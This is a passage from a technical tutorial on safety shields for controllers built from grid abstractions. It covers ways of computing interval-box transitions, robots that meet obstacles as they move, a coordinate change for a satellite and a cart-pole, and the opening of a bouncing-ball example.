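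The water tank does not qualify, because two tanks with the same flows always keep the same difference in level, so $\lambda=1$ and no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the inequality. An approximate bisimulation also does not remove the controller's need for the exact state. Reissig and colleagues note that the relations in both of their counterexamples to alternating simulation are also approximate bisimulations, so a shield that receives only the current cell still needs feedback refinement.

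## A vehicle among obstacles: computing transitions with interval boxes

Under feedback refinement, the abstraction needs an arrow from each cell to every cell the system might be in one control period later. For the water tank, one line of arithmetic per valve position was enough to find them all. A moving vehicle takes more work, because its final position depends on its heading, and a cell contains infinitely many combinations of position and heading. The usual method simulates only the trajectory from the cell's centre and calculates how far any other trajectory starting in the cell can drift from it. Reissig and colleagues computed the DC-9's transitions this way, but the steps are easier to follow for a vehicle moving in two dimensions.

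The vehicle has a position $(x,y)$ and a heading $\theta$. An action sets its speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ for one control period of length $\tau$:

$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=\omega.$$

### From a cell to a box

Let $C$ be a cell with centre $c$ and radii $r$, where $r_i$ is half the cell's width in dimension $i$. Under action $a$, the centre moves to a state $c^+$ by the end of the period. A growth bound is a function $\beta$ that bounds how far apart two trajectories can be after one control period, given how far apart they started. If $s$ is another state in $C$, and $s^+$ is any state it can reach under $a$, then

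$$|s^+-c^+|\ \le\ \beta(|s-c|,a)$$

in each dimension separately. The function must never decrease when the initial gap increases, so $r'=\beta(r,a)$ covers the whole cell. The abstraction then gets an arrow for $a$ from $C$ to every cell that touches the box $[c^+-r',\,c^++r']$.

This rule is sound because every state in $C$ starts within $r$ of the centre, so it ends within $r'$ of $c^+$ and therefore in the box. The abstraction has an arrow to whichever cell contains that final state. The box bounds only the state at the end of the period, so the vehicle could still hit an obstacle before then, a problem covered later in the braking-car example.

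### Deriving the growth bound

Reissig and colleagues derive a growth bound from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial f_i/\partial s_j$. Each entry measures how strongly the rate of change of variable $i$ responds to variable $j$. Suppose the system follows $\dot s=f(s,a)$ plus a disturbance of at most $w_i$ in dimension $i$, and let $e_i$ be the gap between a disturbed trajectory and the undisturbed trajectory of the centre. By the mean value theorem, the difference between the two values of $f_i$ is a sum of the gaps, each multiplied by a partial derivative taken at some point between the two states. Hence

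$$\dot e_i\ \le\ L_{ii}\,e_i+\sum_{j\neq i}L_{ij}\,e_j+w_i,\qquad L_{ii}\ge\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial s_i},\quad L_{ij}\ge\left|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial s_j}\right|.$$

The diagonal entries need no absolute value. If a variable tends back towards a common value, its derivative with respect to itself is negative and the gap shrinks, so keeping the sign allows the bound to include this shrinkage. The other entries need absolute values because the gap in variable $j$ could widen or narrow the gap in another variable, and the bound must cover the worse case.

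The gaps grow fastest when the inequality holds with equality. Solving $\dot\rho=L\rho+w$ from $\rho(0)=r$ gives

$$\beta(r,a)=e^{L\tau}r+\int_0^\tau e^{Ls}\,w\,ds.$$

The first term stretches the original cell, and the second adds up the disturbance over the period, including the growth of any deviation it has already caused. The bounds in $L$ have to hold everywhere the trajectories go during the period, so the calculation starts from a rough region known to contain those trajectories. $L$ may depend on the action.

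### Counting the cells

For the vehicle at speed $v=1$, only two entries of the Jacobian are not zero: $-\sin\theta$, for the effect of heading on $\dot x$, and $\cos\theta$, for its effect on $\dot y$. Neither exceeds 1 in size, so we can take

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $L^2=0$, the series for the exponential stops after two terms, leaving $e^{L\tau}=I+\tau L$. With $\tau=0.3$, cell radii of 0.1 and no disturbance, the new radii are

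$$r'=\begin{pmatrix}0.1+0.3\times0.1\\0.1+0.3\times0.1\\0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.13\\0.13\\0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A heading error of 0.1 radians displaces the vehicle by at most 0.03 over a distance of 0.3. The initial errors in position and heading carry over unchanged.

The cells are 0.2 wide, and the box measures 0.26 by 0.26 by 0.2. Depending on where it lands, the box touches two or three intervals in each position dimension and normally two in heading, for a total of 8, 12 or 18 cells. Suppose the starting cell is centred at the origin with heading 0, grid lines run at odd multiples of 0.1, and the action turns the vehicle at $\omega=1$. The centre ends at about $(0.296,\,0.045,\,0.3)$. The box then covers 0.166 to 0.426 in $x$, −0.085 to 0.175 in $y$ and 0.2 to 0.4 in heading, so it touches two intervals in each dimension and eight cells in total, all of which the vehicle can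 actually reach.

Now suppose uneven ground can change each component of the velocity by at most 0.05 and the turning rate by at most 0.1. The integral is $\tau w+\tfrac12\tau^2Lw=(0.0195,\,0.0195,\,0.03)$, and the radii grow to 0.1495, 0.1495 and 0.13. The lower edge of the box in $y$ moves to −0.1048, just past the grid line at −0.1, which adds a row of four cells and brings the total to twelve.

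Two of those four are spurious. The vehicle can end below $y = -0.1$ only if it starts with a heading near the bottom of the cell's range, and then it also ends with a low heading. The box combines the lowest $y$ with the highest heading because it bounds each variable separately.

### Other ways to enclose the reachable states

The growth bound adds the same margin on both sides of the centre, while mixed monotonicity follows the lower and upper corners of the cell separately. Over the headings that occur in the undisturbed example, −0.1 to 0.4, a larger heading always makes $y$ increase faster. The state that starts with the lowest $y$ and lowest heading therefore keeps the lowest $y$ throughout, and the opposite corner keeps the highest. A larger heading mostly makes $x$ increase more slowly, so the lower bound on $x$ has to use the highest heading.

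A decomposition function expresses this in general. It has two arguments, increases with the first, decreases with the second, and equals the original function when both are the same. If $h$ decomposes a map $g$ in this way, every $s$ in a box $[p,q]$ satisfies

$$h(p,q)\ \le\ h(s,s)=g(s)\ \le\ h(q,p).$$

*Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) uses this rule to compute grid abstractions. For differential equations, the corresponding method simulates both corners as one system with twice as many variables.

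This requires a decomposition function. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) reports that every continuous-time system has a unique tight one, which gives smaller boxes than any other. Finding it can be difficult, and *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) notes that evaluating it may take time exponential in the number of variables. *TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019), which describes a toolbox for computing such boxes, gives a simpler construction from upper and lower bounds on the Jacobian. Where a Jacobian entry can have either sign, the construction adds a correction that widens the box.

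A zonotope can keep the relation between variables that a box loses. It consists of a centre plus any combination of fixed line segments, called generators:

$$Z=\Big\{\,c+\sum_{i=1}^{l}\lambda_i g^{(i)}\ \Big|\ -1\le\lambda_i\le1\,\Big\}.$$

A box is a zonotope whose generators are all parallel to the axes. In the vehicle example, a slanted generator can express that a lower heading comes with a lower $y$, which rules out both spurious cells. A linear system maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For a nonlinear system, the algorithm uses a linear approximation and adds the largest possible error, which *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) bounds using second derivatives.

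These methods give the following widths for the undisturbed example cell. "Global" Jacobian bounds hold for all headings, and "local" bounds hold only for headings from −0.1 to 0.4.

| Method | Width in $x$ | Width in $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | 0.209 | 0.259 |
| Growth bound, global | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Growth bound, local | 0.223 | 0.260 |
| Mixed monotonicity, global | 0.311 | 0.379 |
| Mixed monotonicity, local | 0.221 | 0.259 |
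| Box around a zonotope, linearised once | 0.212 | 0.260 |

The quality of the Jacobian bounds matters at least as much as the choice of method. With global bounds, mixed monotonicity does worse than the growth bound, because it corrects for Jacobian signs that never occur near this cell. Mixed monotonicity gives the exact range in $y$ when the bounds are local.

Building an abstraction repeats the calculation for every cell and action, so the time and memory each box takes also matter. Meyer and colleagues point out that two corner vectors fully describe a box and that the intersection of two boxes is again a box. The growth bound and mixed monotonicity each need one simulation per cell and action. More elaborate sets fit more tightly but take more memory and are harder to intersect with cells.

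Zonotopes also accumulate generators, so the software has to simplify them occasionally. If it replaces them with boxes at every step, the error builds up, which *RAZeR* (2026) calls the wrapping effect. For example, if a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that encloses it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide. If each enclosing square is then rotated and enclosed in the same way, after eight steps the original square has returned to its starting position, but the enclosing one is 16 times as wide. A grid abstraction has the same weakness whatever method computes its transitions, because at the end of each control period it records only which cells the set touched. Zonotopes can therefore reduce the error within a period but not the error that the grid adds between periods.

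### Numerical errors

The soundness argument assumes that $c^+$ is exact, but a computer approximates it. In the example with uneven ground, the box extends past the grid line at $y=-0.1$ by less than 0.005. An integration method that placed the centre 0.005 too high would miss the row of four cells below that line. The vehicle can reach two of those cells, so the abstraction would no longer be sound.

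Rounding can have the same effect when the edge of a box lies on a grid line. This happens in the heading dimension when the vehicle drives straight ahead. The last digit of the calculation then determines whether the neighbouring cells count as touched.

Meyer and colleagues write that their toolbox neglects its integration method's error. A shield built from such boxes is probably safe if the integration is accurate and the boxes have some slack, but the soundness theorem doesn't cover it. Bounding the total numerical error and adding that bound to the boxes' radii restores the guarantee, but introduces a few more transitions.

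The toolbox has a similar gap in a more precise version of mixed monotonicity, which uses the sensitivity of the final state to the initial state. If every sensitivity keeps the same sign throughout the cell, as in the undisturbed example, the resulting box is exact. However, this method also requires bounds on the sensitivities. Meyer and colleagues can compute guaranteed bounds, which tend to be too loose, or estimate much better ones from samples, but these are not guaranteed.

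### A vehicle in a maze

Reissig and colleagues tested the growth bound on a vehicle with front-wheel steering in a maze about 10 units wide. Their model is slightly more complicated than the one above, but again only a difference in heading makes neighbouring trajectories drift apart. They use the same control period of 0.3 and position cells 0.2 wide, and divide the full circle of headings into 35 intervals, which gives $51\times51\times35=91{,}035$ cells. Since the heading intervals wrap around, the model stays finite however many times the vehicle turns.

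The controller has 49 actions, which combine seven speeds with seven steering angles. It must drive the vehicle back and forth between two regions forever without hitting an obstacle. The abstraction has 37,266,181 transitions, an average of about eight per cell and action over the whole grid. Computing them took 2.25 seconds on an Intel Core i7 processor, and solving the game took another 0.54 seconds. An earlier method took 13,509 seconds for the abstraction and 535 seconds for the solution on a similar problem with a simpler task. Its older processor can hardly explain the 6,000-fold difference in abstraction time.

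The experiment also shows that a loose growth bound can leave the game without a solution. The bound depends on the action, because a slower vehicle travels a shorter distance in each period, so the same heading error displaces it less. At a speed of 0.3 with the wheels straight, the position radii grow by about 0.008 per period, compared with 0.029 in the fastest and sharpest turn. When Reissig and colleagues used the largest growth for every action, the number of transitions rose by only 16 per cent, to 43,288,873, but the extra transitions left the vehicle without a guaranteed route through the maze.

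A finer grid would reduce the overestimate but add cells. Reissig and colleagues describe an alternative in which each cell is covered with several smaller boxes. The method simulates the centre of each box and adds an arrow from the original cell to every cell that touches any of the results. This makes the abstraction more work to build but doesn't enlarge the game's state space.

### Obstacles that appear along the way

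The maze was known in advance, but a robot exploring a building discovers obstacles as it moves. Each discovery changes the set of safe states, so a shield computed for the old set may no longer be safe. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) split the shield computation into a phase before the robot sets out and a quick update at each step.

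The shield monitors a square region around the robot, which a uniform grid divides into cells. Nearby obstacles don't change the transitions, so the abstraction needs to be computed only once. Corsi and colleagues then solve a separate safety game for each position cell, as though that cell contained the only obstacle. Each game yields an "atomic" shield that allows every action that is safe in the abstraction with respect to that obstacle.

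When the robot sees several obstacles, the program takes the atomic shields for the cells they occupy and keeps only the actions that every shield allows. This may leave the robot without a safe action. Suppose that in some state one obstacle can be avoided only by turning left and another only by turning right. The two shields then have no allowed action in common, so the program removes this state and runs the elimination procedure used for the water tank on the remaining states.

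The result is the same shield that a fresh computation would produce. Any strategy that avoids all the obstacles also avoids each one separately. The atomic shields allow all safe actions, so each of them includes every action the strategy uses. The intersection therefore keeps every safe strategy, and the elimination removes only actions that could lead to a dead end. This method is faster than starting again because the atomic shields have already ruled out many transitions, which shortens each round and tends to reduce the number of rounds.

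To handle obstacles outside the visible region, Corsi and colleagues surround the region with an artificial fence and treat the fence as unsafe, so the shield guarantees that the robot can stay inside the region forever if necessary. After each step, the program computes a shield for the new region. If the new shield has no safe action at the robot's current position, perhaps because an obstacle has just come into view, the robot keeps using the old one. The old shield is still valid as long as obstacles don't move, because it doesn't depend on anything beyond its fence. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action under this rule, provided it had one at the start.

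In their experiments, the robot follows the vehicle equations in discrete steps of 0.1 seconds, with five speeds, 17 turning rates and small disturbances in position and heading. The visible region extends one unit in each direction, and the fence is 0.3 units thick. A learned controller that knows the entire map proposes actions. If the shield forbids one, it substitutes the nearest allowed action. The preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes on a personal computer:

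| Cell width ($x$, $y$, heading) | Computing transitions | Computing atomic shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Corsi and colleagues compare the combined method with two extremes. The first prepares a shield for every possible combination of obstacles, which is infeasible because even the coarsest grid has 400 visible position cells, giving $2^{400}$ combinations. The second does no advance computation and solves the whole game again at every step. On 70 random navigation tasks for each grid, the combined method was almost always faster than the second, and up to five times faster on the finest grid.

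Its average time per step still ranged from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, while the control period is a tenth of a second. A robot moving at full speed would often have to continue with an old shield, or stop, until the new one was ready. This delays the robot but doesn't necessarily endanger it, because the old shield remains valid as long as the obstacles don't move.

The safety rate was 100 per cent, which Corsi and colleagues call unsurprising because the shields are correct by construction. The tests were simulations, so they provide little evidence about whether the model fits a physical robot. In the model, the robot moves in a straight line during each step and then changes its heading. A robot turning continuously at the highest speed and turning rate would deviate from this line by about 0.008 units. The model allows a disturbance of 0.01 in each position coordinate,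 which covers the deviation but leaves little room for wheel slip or other errors.

The robot also sometimes got stuck. Safety alone doesn't rule this out, because a robot that circles forever in front of an obstacle satisfies the shield.

### From three dimensions to a robot arm

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven angular velocities, so even ten intervals per variable would give $10^{14}$ cells. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) controls such an arm with a grid abstraction that models only the position and velocity of its hand, which takes at most six variables. A lower-level controller calculates the joint torques needed to give the hand a desired acceleration, so the abstraction can treat the hand as a point whose acceleration the agent chooses. The disturbance term has to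 cover any error in producing that acceleration. The growth bound has the same form as the vehicle's, with velocity in place of heading, so the position radius grows by the control period times the velocity radius.

For a fixed scene in simulation, computing the transitions took 75 seconds and solving the game took 215 seconds. Looking up an action afterwards took 0.05 milliseconds on average. When obstacles or targets change, the program keeps the transitions and uses parallel processing to solve a new game over a limited number of steps. This took an average of 155 milliseconds in simulation and 153 milliseconds on a physical arm, where one solution in twenty took more than 410 milliseconds. These times are shorter than most of those Corsi and colleagues report, but the games are different: their method guarantees safety forever, while the arm's controller guarantees only that the hand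 will reach its target safely within the chosen number of steps.

The simulated arm completed 94 per cent of 150 tasks with changing targets or obstacles, and the physical arm completed 27 of 30. Neither arm violated safety, and in the trials they did not complete, they stopped or ran out of time. The safest of the five alternatives tested in simulation, a filter that corrects each command without planning ahead, violated safety in two of 150 trials (1.3 per cent). This difference is too small to show that the grid method is safer than the filter, but the filter completed only 83 per cent of the tasks. The other four alternatives violated safety in 3.3 to 9.3 per cent of trials. Thirty trials on the physical arm are too few to rule out a true violation rate of several per cent.

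The guarantee for the arm is also narrower than the one for the vehicle. Narendra and colleagues estimated the disturbance bound conservatively from recorded motions rather than proving it. The guarantee holds only if the obstacle map stays accurate between camera updates, which come ten times a second. The abstraction contains only the hand, with a safety margin for the hand and its tool, so the guarantee does not cover elbow collisions.

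## A satellite in orbit: why coarse grids forbid safe actions

Tighter boxes reduce the error within one control period, but a grid can forbid safe actions even when all its transitions are exact. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) gives an extreme example. A point circles an obstacle at a constant distance, so every orbit that misses the obstacle is safe forever. The safety game removes every cell of a coarse grid in $x$ and $y$, but only the cells that touch the obstacle in an equally coarse grid in polar coordinates. For a satellite that can steer, the same change of coordinates gives a shield with about a sixth of the cells.

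### Three ways to lose a safe action

Some of the loss occurs at the edge of the unsafe set, because cells that straddle the edge count as unsafe. Every state in such a cell lies within one cell diagonal of an unsafe state, so this loss is confined to a strip along the edge. Halving the cell width halves the maximum width of the strip, but fitting a curved edge closely can take many boxes. In *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, Zhang and Yap's (2026) program used 213 boxes to cover a parabolic arc without straying more than 0.3 from it, 2,389 for a tolerance of 0.1 and 46,421 for 0.02.

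Merging the states of a cell produced the spurious sequences in the water tank's two-litre model. Here it can also rule out safe actions in states far from anything unsafe. Once per period, a path in the model can switch to a more dangerous state in the same cell. Each switch covers at most one cell diagonal, but the number of switches is unlimited, so together they can cover a large distance.

The shield also has to allow or forbid each action for a whole cell at once. Suppose a position $x$ must stay in the range from 0 up to, but not including, 1. In each period the position doubles, and the agent subtracts either 0 or 1:

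$$x^+=2x-a,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

The safe action is to subtract 0 when the position is below 0.5 and to subtract 1 when it is 0.5 or above, so the agent can stay in the range forever. But if a single cell covers the whole range, subtracting 0 can take the position almost to 2, and subtracting 1 can take it down to −1. Neither action is safe throughout the cell, so solving the game removes the cell. Splitting the range into two cells of width 0.5 recovers every safe action.

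In this example, neighbouring trajectories move apart. *Dionysos.jl* (2024), which describes a software platform for abstraction-based control, points out that a constant command in such cells adds many possible successors to the abstraction. The platform can instead vary the command with the exact state inside a cell. *State-feedback Abstractions for Optimal Control of Piecewise-affine Systems* (2022) similarly attaches a small feedback controller to each transition. For example, if the agent above could subtract any amount, subtracting $2x-0.5$ would bring every state in the cell to 0.5. Calbert and colleagues note that the number of possible successors directly affects whether the abstract problem has a solution. But a shield has to judge the agent's own commands, so changing the cells is more natural.

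### A point on a circle

The point in Brorholt and colleagues' example is a harmonic oscillator, which follows the equations

$$\dot x=y,\qquad \dot y=-x.$$

Its squared distance from the origin, $x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $2x\dot x+2y\dot y=2xy-2yx=0$, so the point stays on a circle. It moves clockwise at one radian per unit of time. With a control period of 1.2, each step is a rotation by 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees:

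$$(x,y)\ \to\ (0.362x+0.932y,\ -0.932x+0.362y).$$

The unsafe set is a disc around the origin. There is nothing to steer, so requiring a common action cannot cause loss here.

The cells are 1 wide. Suppose that the grid runs from −2 to 2 in both directions, which gives 16 cells, and that the disc has a radius of 0.5. Suppose also that leaving the grid counts as safe, so the game removes cells only because of the disc. The table gives one state from each kind of cell. One example is enough for four cells because a quarter turn of the grid maps each cell to another of the same kind.

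| Cells | A state in one of them | One period later | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four central cells | (0.2, 0.2), inside the disc | | At the start |
| Four side cells, such as $x$ from 1 to 2 and $y$ from 0 to 1 | (1, 0) | (0.36, −0.93), in a central cell | In round 1 |
| Four side cells, such as $x$ from 1 to 2 and $y$ from −1 to 0 | (1, −0.05) | (0.32, −0.95), in a central cell | In round 1 |
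| Four corner cells | (1, 1) | (1.29, −0.57), in a side cell | In round 2 |

After two rounds no cells are left. The central cells are removed because each contains part of the disc, although most of their area is safe, and the other twelve are removed because of merging. For example, a point that starts at (1, 1) is at (1.29, −0.57) after one period and at (−0.06, −1.41) after two, always 1.41 from the origin. The model does not record that distance. Once the point is in the side cell, the model must also include a start from (1, −0.05), which is only 1.00 from the origin and leads to a central cell. In the model, a point that starts 1.41 from the origin can therefore reach the disc in two periods, although no real orbit ever gets closer to the disc.

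A finer grid cannot help if the transitions are exact and the guarantee has to hold forever, although Brorholt and colleagues suggest that it could. A step of 1.2 radians is an irrational fraction of a full turn, so a point that keeps taking such steps eventually comes arbitrarily close to every position on its circle. For the point's cell to remain, the cells all the way round the circle must remain too, and the same applies to every other state in those cells. The remaining region would therefore have to consist of complete rings with round edges. Finitely many rectangles cannot form a round edge, so solving the game eventually removes every cell that contains a state whose whole orbit fits on the grid.

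A finer grid guarantees safety for longer. The model underestimates the distance from the origin by at most one cell diagonal per period, so a spurious path takes more periods to reach the disc when the cells are smaller. This is enough for a task of fixed length, but not for a shield that has to work indefinitely.

Zhang and Yap use the same equations to measure the wrapping effect. They follow a small square around the circle and cover it with boxes, to within 0.02, at nine moments during one full turn. When their program encloses the square in an upright box after each step, it needs more and more boxes. When it tracks the square's orientation, it needs exactly 85 at all nine moments. A grid abstraction cannot store the orientation, but the designer can choose cells that keep their shape as the system moves.

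### The same point in polar coordinates

Polar coordinates describe the point by its distance $r=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ from the origin and its angle $\theta$. In one control period the angle decreases by 1.2 and the distance stays the same:

$$(\theta,r)\ \to\ (\theta-1.2,\ r).$$

If we divide the distances from 0 to 2 into two intervals of width 1, and the full circle of angles into eight equal intervals, we again get 16 cells, in two rings of eight. The inner ring overlaps the disc, so its cells count as unsafe from the start. Each cell in the outer ring leads to two other cells in the outer ring, so round 1 removes nothing and the computation stops. Three quarters of the grid's area is still safe.

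States between 0.5 and 1 from the origin remain forbidden because their cells straddle the edge of the disc. Moving the boundary between the rings to 0.5 lets the model classify every state correctly.

These cells still merge states, since the model doesn't record the exact distance or angle. But two states in the same cell always stay in the same ring, so switching between them never brings a path closer to the disc. This problem doesn't even require the angle, and nothing is lost by using a model whose only variable is $r$, with a boundary at 0.5. That model has two states, each of which leads back to itself.

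### Why the transformed shield is sound

In general, a map $f$ converts each original state $s$ into a point $f(s)$ in the new coordinates, where the designer lays the grid. With $R(s,a)$ again for the states that the system can reach in one step, the abstraction has a transition

$$C\xrightarrow{a}C'\quad\text{if and only if}\quad f(s)\in C\ \text{ and }\ f(s')\in C'\ \text{ for some } s \text{ and some } s'\in R(s,a).$$

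A cell counts as safe at the start if every original state that $f$ sends into it is safe. The game is the same as before and produces a shield $\nu$ on the cells. In the original coordinates, the shield is

$$\sigma(s)=\nu([f(s)]).$$

Brorholt and colleagues prove that $\sigma$ is safe on the original system if $\nu$ is safe on the transformed grid. The proof is the same as for ordinary grids, except that it uses the cell of $f(s)$ instead of the cell of $s$. The transition rule again ensures that the abstraction includes every move the original system can make, so an allowed action always leads to a safe cell.

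The feedback refinement relation $Q$ pairs each state $s$ with the cell that contains $f(s)$. Boxes in the new coordinates correspond to curved cells in the old ones, but the soundness proof does not require cells to be rectangular. Their shape matters only for convenience, because a computer can easily store boxes and find the one that contains a given point.

Computing the transitions usually requires the inverse of $f$ as well. A program can easily pick a point $t$ in a cell of the new grid, but the designer normally has equations only for the original system. The program therefore converts $t$ back to an original state, simulates one control period, and converts the result:

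$$t\ \to\ s\in f^{-1}(t)\ \to\ s'\in R(s,a)\ \to\ f(s').$$

If $f$ sends several states to the same point, $f^{-1}(t)$ is a set, and the program has to account for every state in it. For instance, if $f$ keeps only the distance from the origin, the point $r=1.5$ stands for a whole circle. This is harmless for the oscillator, but an obstacle on one side of the circle would make the entire ring unsafe. The finished shield needs only $f$, which it uses to look up the cell of the current state.

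Brorholt and colleagues' proof also tacitly assumes that $f$ never sends a safe and an unsafe state to the same point. Otherwise, a point could count as safe because of the safe state while also representing the unsafe one. The condition above, that every original state in a safe cell must be safe, rules this out. Their later tool, UPPAAL COSHY, lets users write $f$ and its inverse, so users are responsible for getting both right.

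A change of coordinates can also tighten the boxes within a single control period. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* applies mixed monotonicity after a linear transformation, so a box in the new coordinates is a slanted box in the old ones. In some cases the transformed system is fully monotone, meaning that increasing one variable never makes another grow more slowly. The method then gives the smallest enclosing box with that slant. One can also intersect enclosures from several coordinate systems, since the state must lie in all of them.

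### Steering the satellite

The satellite in Brorholt and colleagues' main experiment circles the origin like the oscillator, but the agent can change the radius of its path. In each control period, the agent chooses to continue ahead, move outwards or move inwards. It must avoid obstacles and earns reward by visiting destinations.

Steering makes it possible for a grid in $x$ and $y$ to work at all. In such a model, the distance from the origin may appear to shrink by up to one cell diagonal per period. If the satellite can move outwards by a distance $d$ in the same time, it can cancel this apparent drift, provided that

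$$\sqrt2\,w\le d,$$

where $w$ is the cell width. The cells therefore have to be small compared with the distance the satellite can move outwards or inwards in one period, even in regions where simply continuing ahead would be safe. In polar coordinates, continuing ahead keeps the satellite in the same ring, so there is no such drift to cancel. The polar grid doesn't fit everything equally well, though. A round obstacle away from the origin is not a box in polar coordinates, so some cells still straddle its edge.

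Near an obstacle, the states in a cell may also have no safe action in common. If the satellite approaches the obstacle almost head-on, it may have to pass on the outside from one state and on the inside from another in the same cell.

Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield on each grid, then trained one agent with each shield and another with no shield. A higher return means the agent did better at visiting destinations.

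| Shield | Cells | Computing time | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.123 |
| Original coordinates | 176,400 | 2 min 41 s | 0.786 |
| Polar coordinates | 27,300 | 10 s | 1.499 |

The polar grid has less than a sixth as many cells as the original, and its shield took about a sixteenth of the time to compute. The agent with the original shield had a return 30 per cent lower than the unshielded agent's, as one would expect from a shield that blocks useful routes. The agent with the polar shield had a return 33 per cent higher than the unshielded agent's. Since a shield only removes options, either it made good behaviour easier to learn, or collisions reduced the unshielded agent's return.

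Brorholt and colleagues matched the grid sizes by eye, and each shield allows some actions that the other forbids, so these figures don't measure how many cells each coordinate system needs for the same permissiveness. The difference in returns shows only that this particular polar shield suited the task better. A finer grid in the original coordinates might have narrowed the gap.

When two sound shields overlap in this way, a designer can combine them by allowing every action that at least one of them allows. An action allowed by the polar shield leads only to states from which that shield can keep the satellite safe, and the same holds for the other shield. So after every step, at least one of them still allows a safe action. The combined shield is at least as permissive as either, but it requires storing both.

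The computation builds on the 2023 method that estimates transitions from samples, according to the notes published with the code (copied on Ecosyste.ms as *State-space Transformation Shielding*). The soundness theorem therefore covers the satellite's shields only if the samples missed no transition. The notes also describe an extra step that adjusts the satellite's shield to keep it safe in the imprecise simulations of UPPAAL, the program used for training.

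### A pole on a cart

The satellite's distance from the origin changes only when the agent steers, so it is an obvious choice of coordinate. The choice is less obvious in the cart-pole problem, a standard test for learning agents. A pole stands on a cart, and in each control period the agent pushes the cart left or right. Brorholt and colleagues' shield has to keep the pole upright, and its grid covers only the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$.

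On a grid of 20 by 20 cells in these two variables, the game removes every cell. A pole leaning to the right is easy to save if it is already swinging back to the left, but may be past saving if it is still falling to the right. The safe states therefore form a slanted band, in which larger angles go with lower velocities. Suppose the band has slope $m$ and a height of $h$ in the $\omega$ direction. A cell of width $\Delta\theta$ and height $\Delta\omega$ fits inside only if

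$$\Delta\omega+|m|\,\Delta\theta\le h.$$

If the band is steep or narrow, a coarse cell extends outside the band wherever the grid places it. The game then starts with few cells, and spurious transitions can remove them.

Brorholt and colleagues straighten the band. They first run the elimination for only three rounds in the original coordinates, which leaves a rough outline of the region that may turn out to be safe. They then fit a polynomial $p(\theta)$ to the outline and measure the angular velocity relative to this curve:

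$$f(\theta,\omega)=(\theta,\ \omega-p(\theta)).$$

The inverse adds $p(\theta)$ back. In the new coordinates the band is roughly horizontal, so the term with $|m|$ almost disappears and taller cells fit inside the band. Running the game to completion on another 20 by 20 grid now leaves enough safe cells for a shield.

The theorem holds for any choice of $p$, so the shield is sound even though the three-round outline is not itself a safe region and the polynomial only approximates it. A poor fit merely makes the shield more conservative, or leaves it with no safe cells, so a designer can try several curves and keep the one that works best.

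The gain is smaller than for the satellite. The notes on Ecosyste.ms give settings for a shield in the original coordinates on a 30 by 30 grid, so the polynomial reduces the number of cells from 900 to 400. A slightly finer grid could solve the problem without the polynomial.

Finding good coordinates requires either a quantity that stays nearly constant as the system moves or a reasonable guess at the shape of the safe region. The satellite's radius stays nearly constant, as does the mechanical energy of a bouncing ball between bounces. For the cart-pole, a few rounds of the game gave a reasonable guess at the shape, but the guess was easy to use only because the region was two-dimensional with a simple outline.

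Brorholt and colleagues could compute a shield that kept the pole upright or one that kept the cart within its permitted range, but not one that did both. The combined problem needs all four variables, and even 20 intervals for each would give 160,000 cells. Its safe region is also harder to straighten. To move the cart back towards the middle without dropping the pole, the agent must first make the pole lean that way, so the safe angles and angular velocities depend on the cart's position and speed. The notes leave finding a transformation that works on a grid of feasible size to future research.

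## A bouncing ball: rigorous reachability against simulation

In their 2023 paper on the sampling method behind the satellite's shield, Brorholt and colleagues use a bouncing ball as the running example. An agent has to keep the ball bouncing by hitting it from above, and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit. The ball's motion between bounces is easy to calculate, but its velocity changes sign instantly when it touches the floor, which makes the exact transitions between cells much harder to compute.

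### The rules of the game

The state consists of the height $p$ in metres and the velocity $v$ in metres per second, with upward velocities positive. After a time $t$ in free flight, the ball is in the state

$$F((p,v),t)=(p+vt-4.905\,t^2,\ v-9.81\,t).$$

Each bounce reverses the ball's velocity and multiplies it by a random factor $\beta$ between 0.85 and 0.97. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up and is not falling faster than 4 m/s. If the ball is falling more slowly than that, the hit speeds it up to 4 m/s. If it is rising at speed $v$, the hit sends it down at a speed between $0.9v+4$ and $v+4$. A hit on the way up therefore adds much more energy than one at the top of the arc.

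The ball counts as dead when it is within a centimetre of the floor and moving at 1 m/s or less. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up, and to rise that high from the floor it needs a speed of 8.9 m/s. A ball dropped from 7 metres may reach only 5.1 metres after one bad bounce and 3.7 metres after two. From then on no hit can work, although the ball takes about ten more seconds to count as dead even if every bounce is as bad as possible. The shield therefore has to force a hit before the second bounce.

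### Why the jump is hard

The abstraction needs to know which cells the ball can reach in one control period $P=0.1$. If the agent doesn't hit and the ball bounces at most once, cell $C$ leads to cell $C'$ exactly when some state $(p,v)$ in $C$ satisfies one of two conditions. Either free flight ends in $C'$,

$$F((p,v),P)\in C',$$

or the ball bounces on the way, and for some factor $\beta$, time $t'\le P$ and impact velocity $v'$,

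$$F((p,v),t')=(0,v')\quad\text{and}\quad F((0,-\beta v'),\,P-t')\in C'.$$

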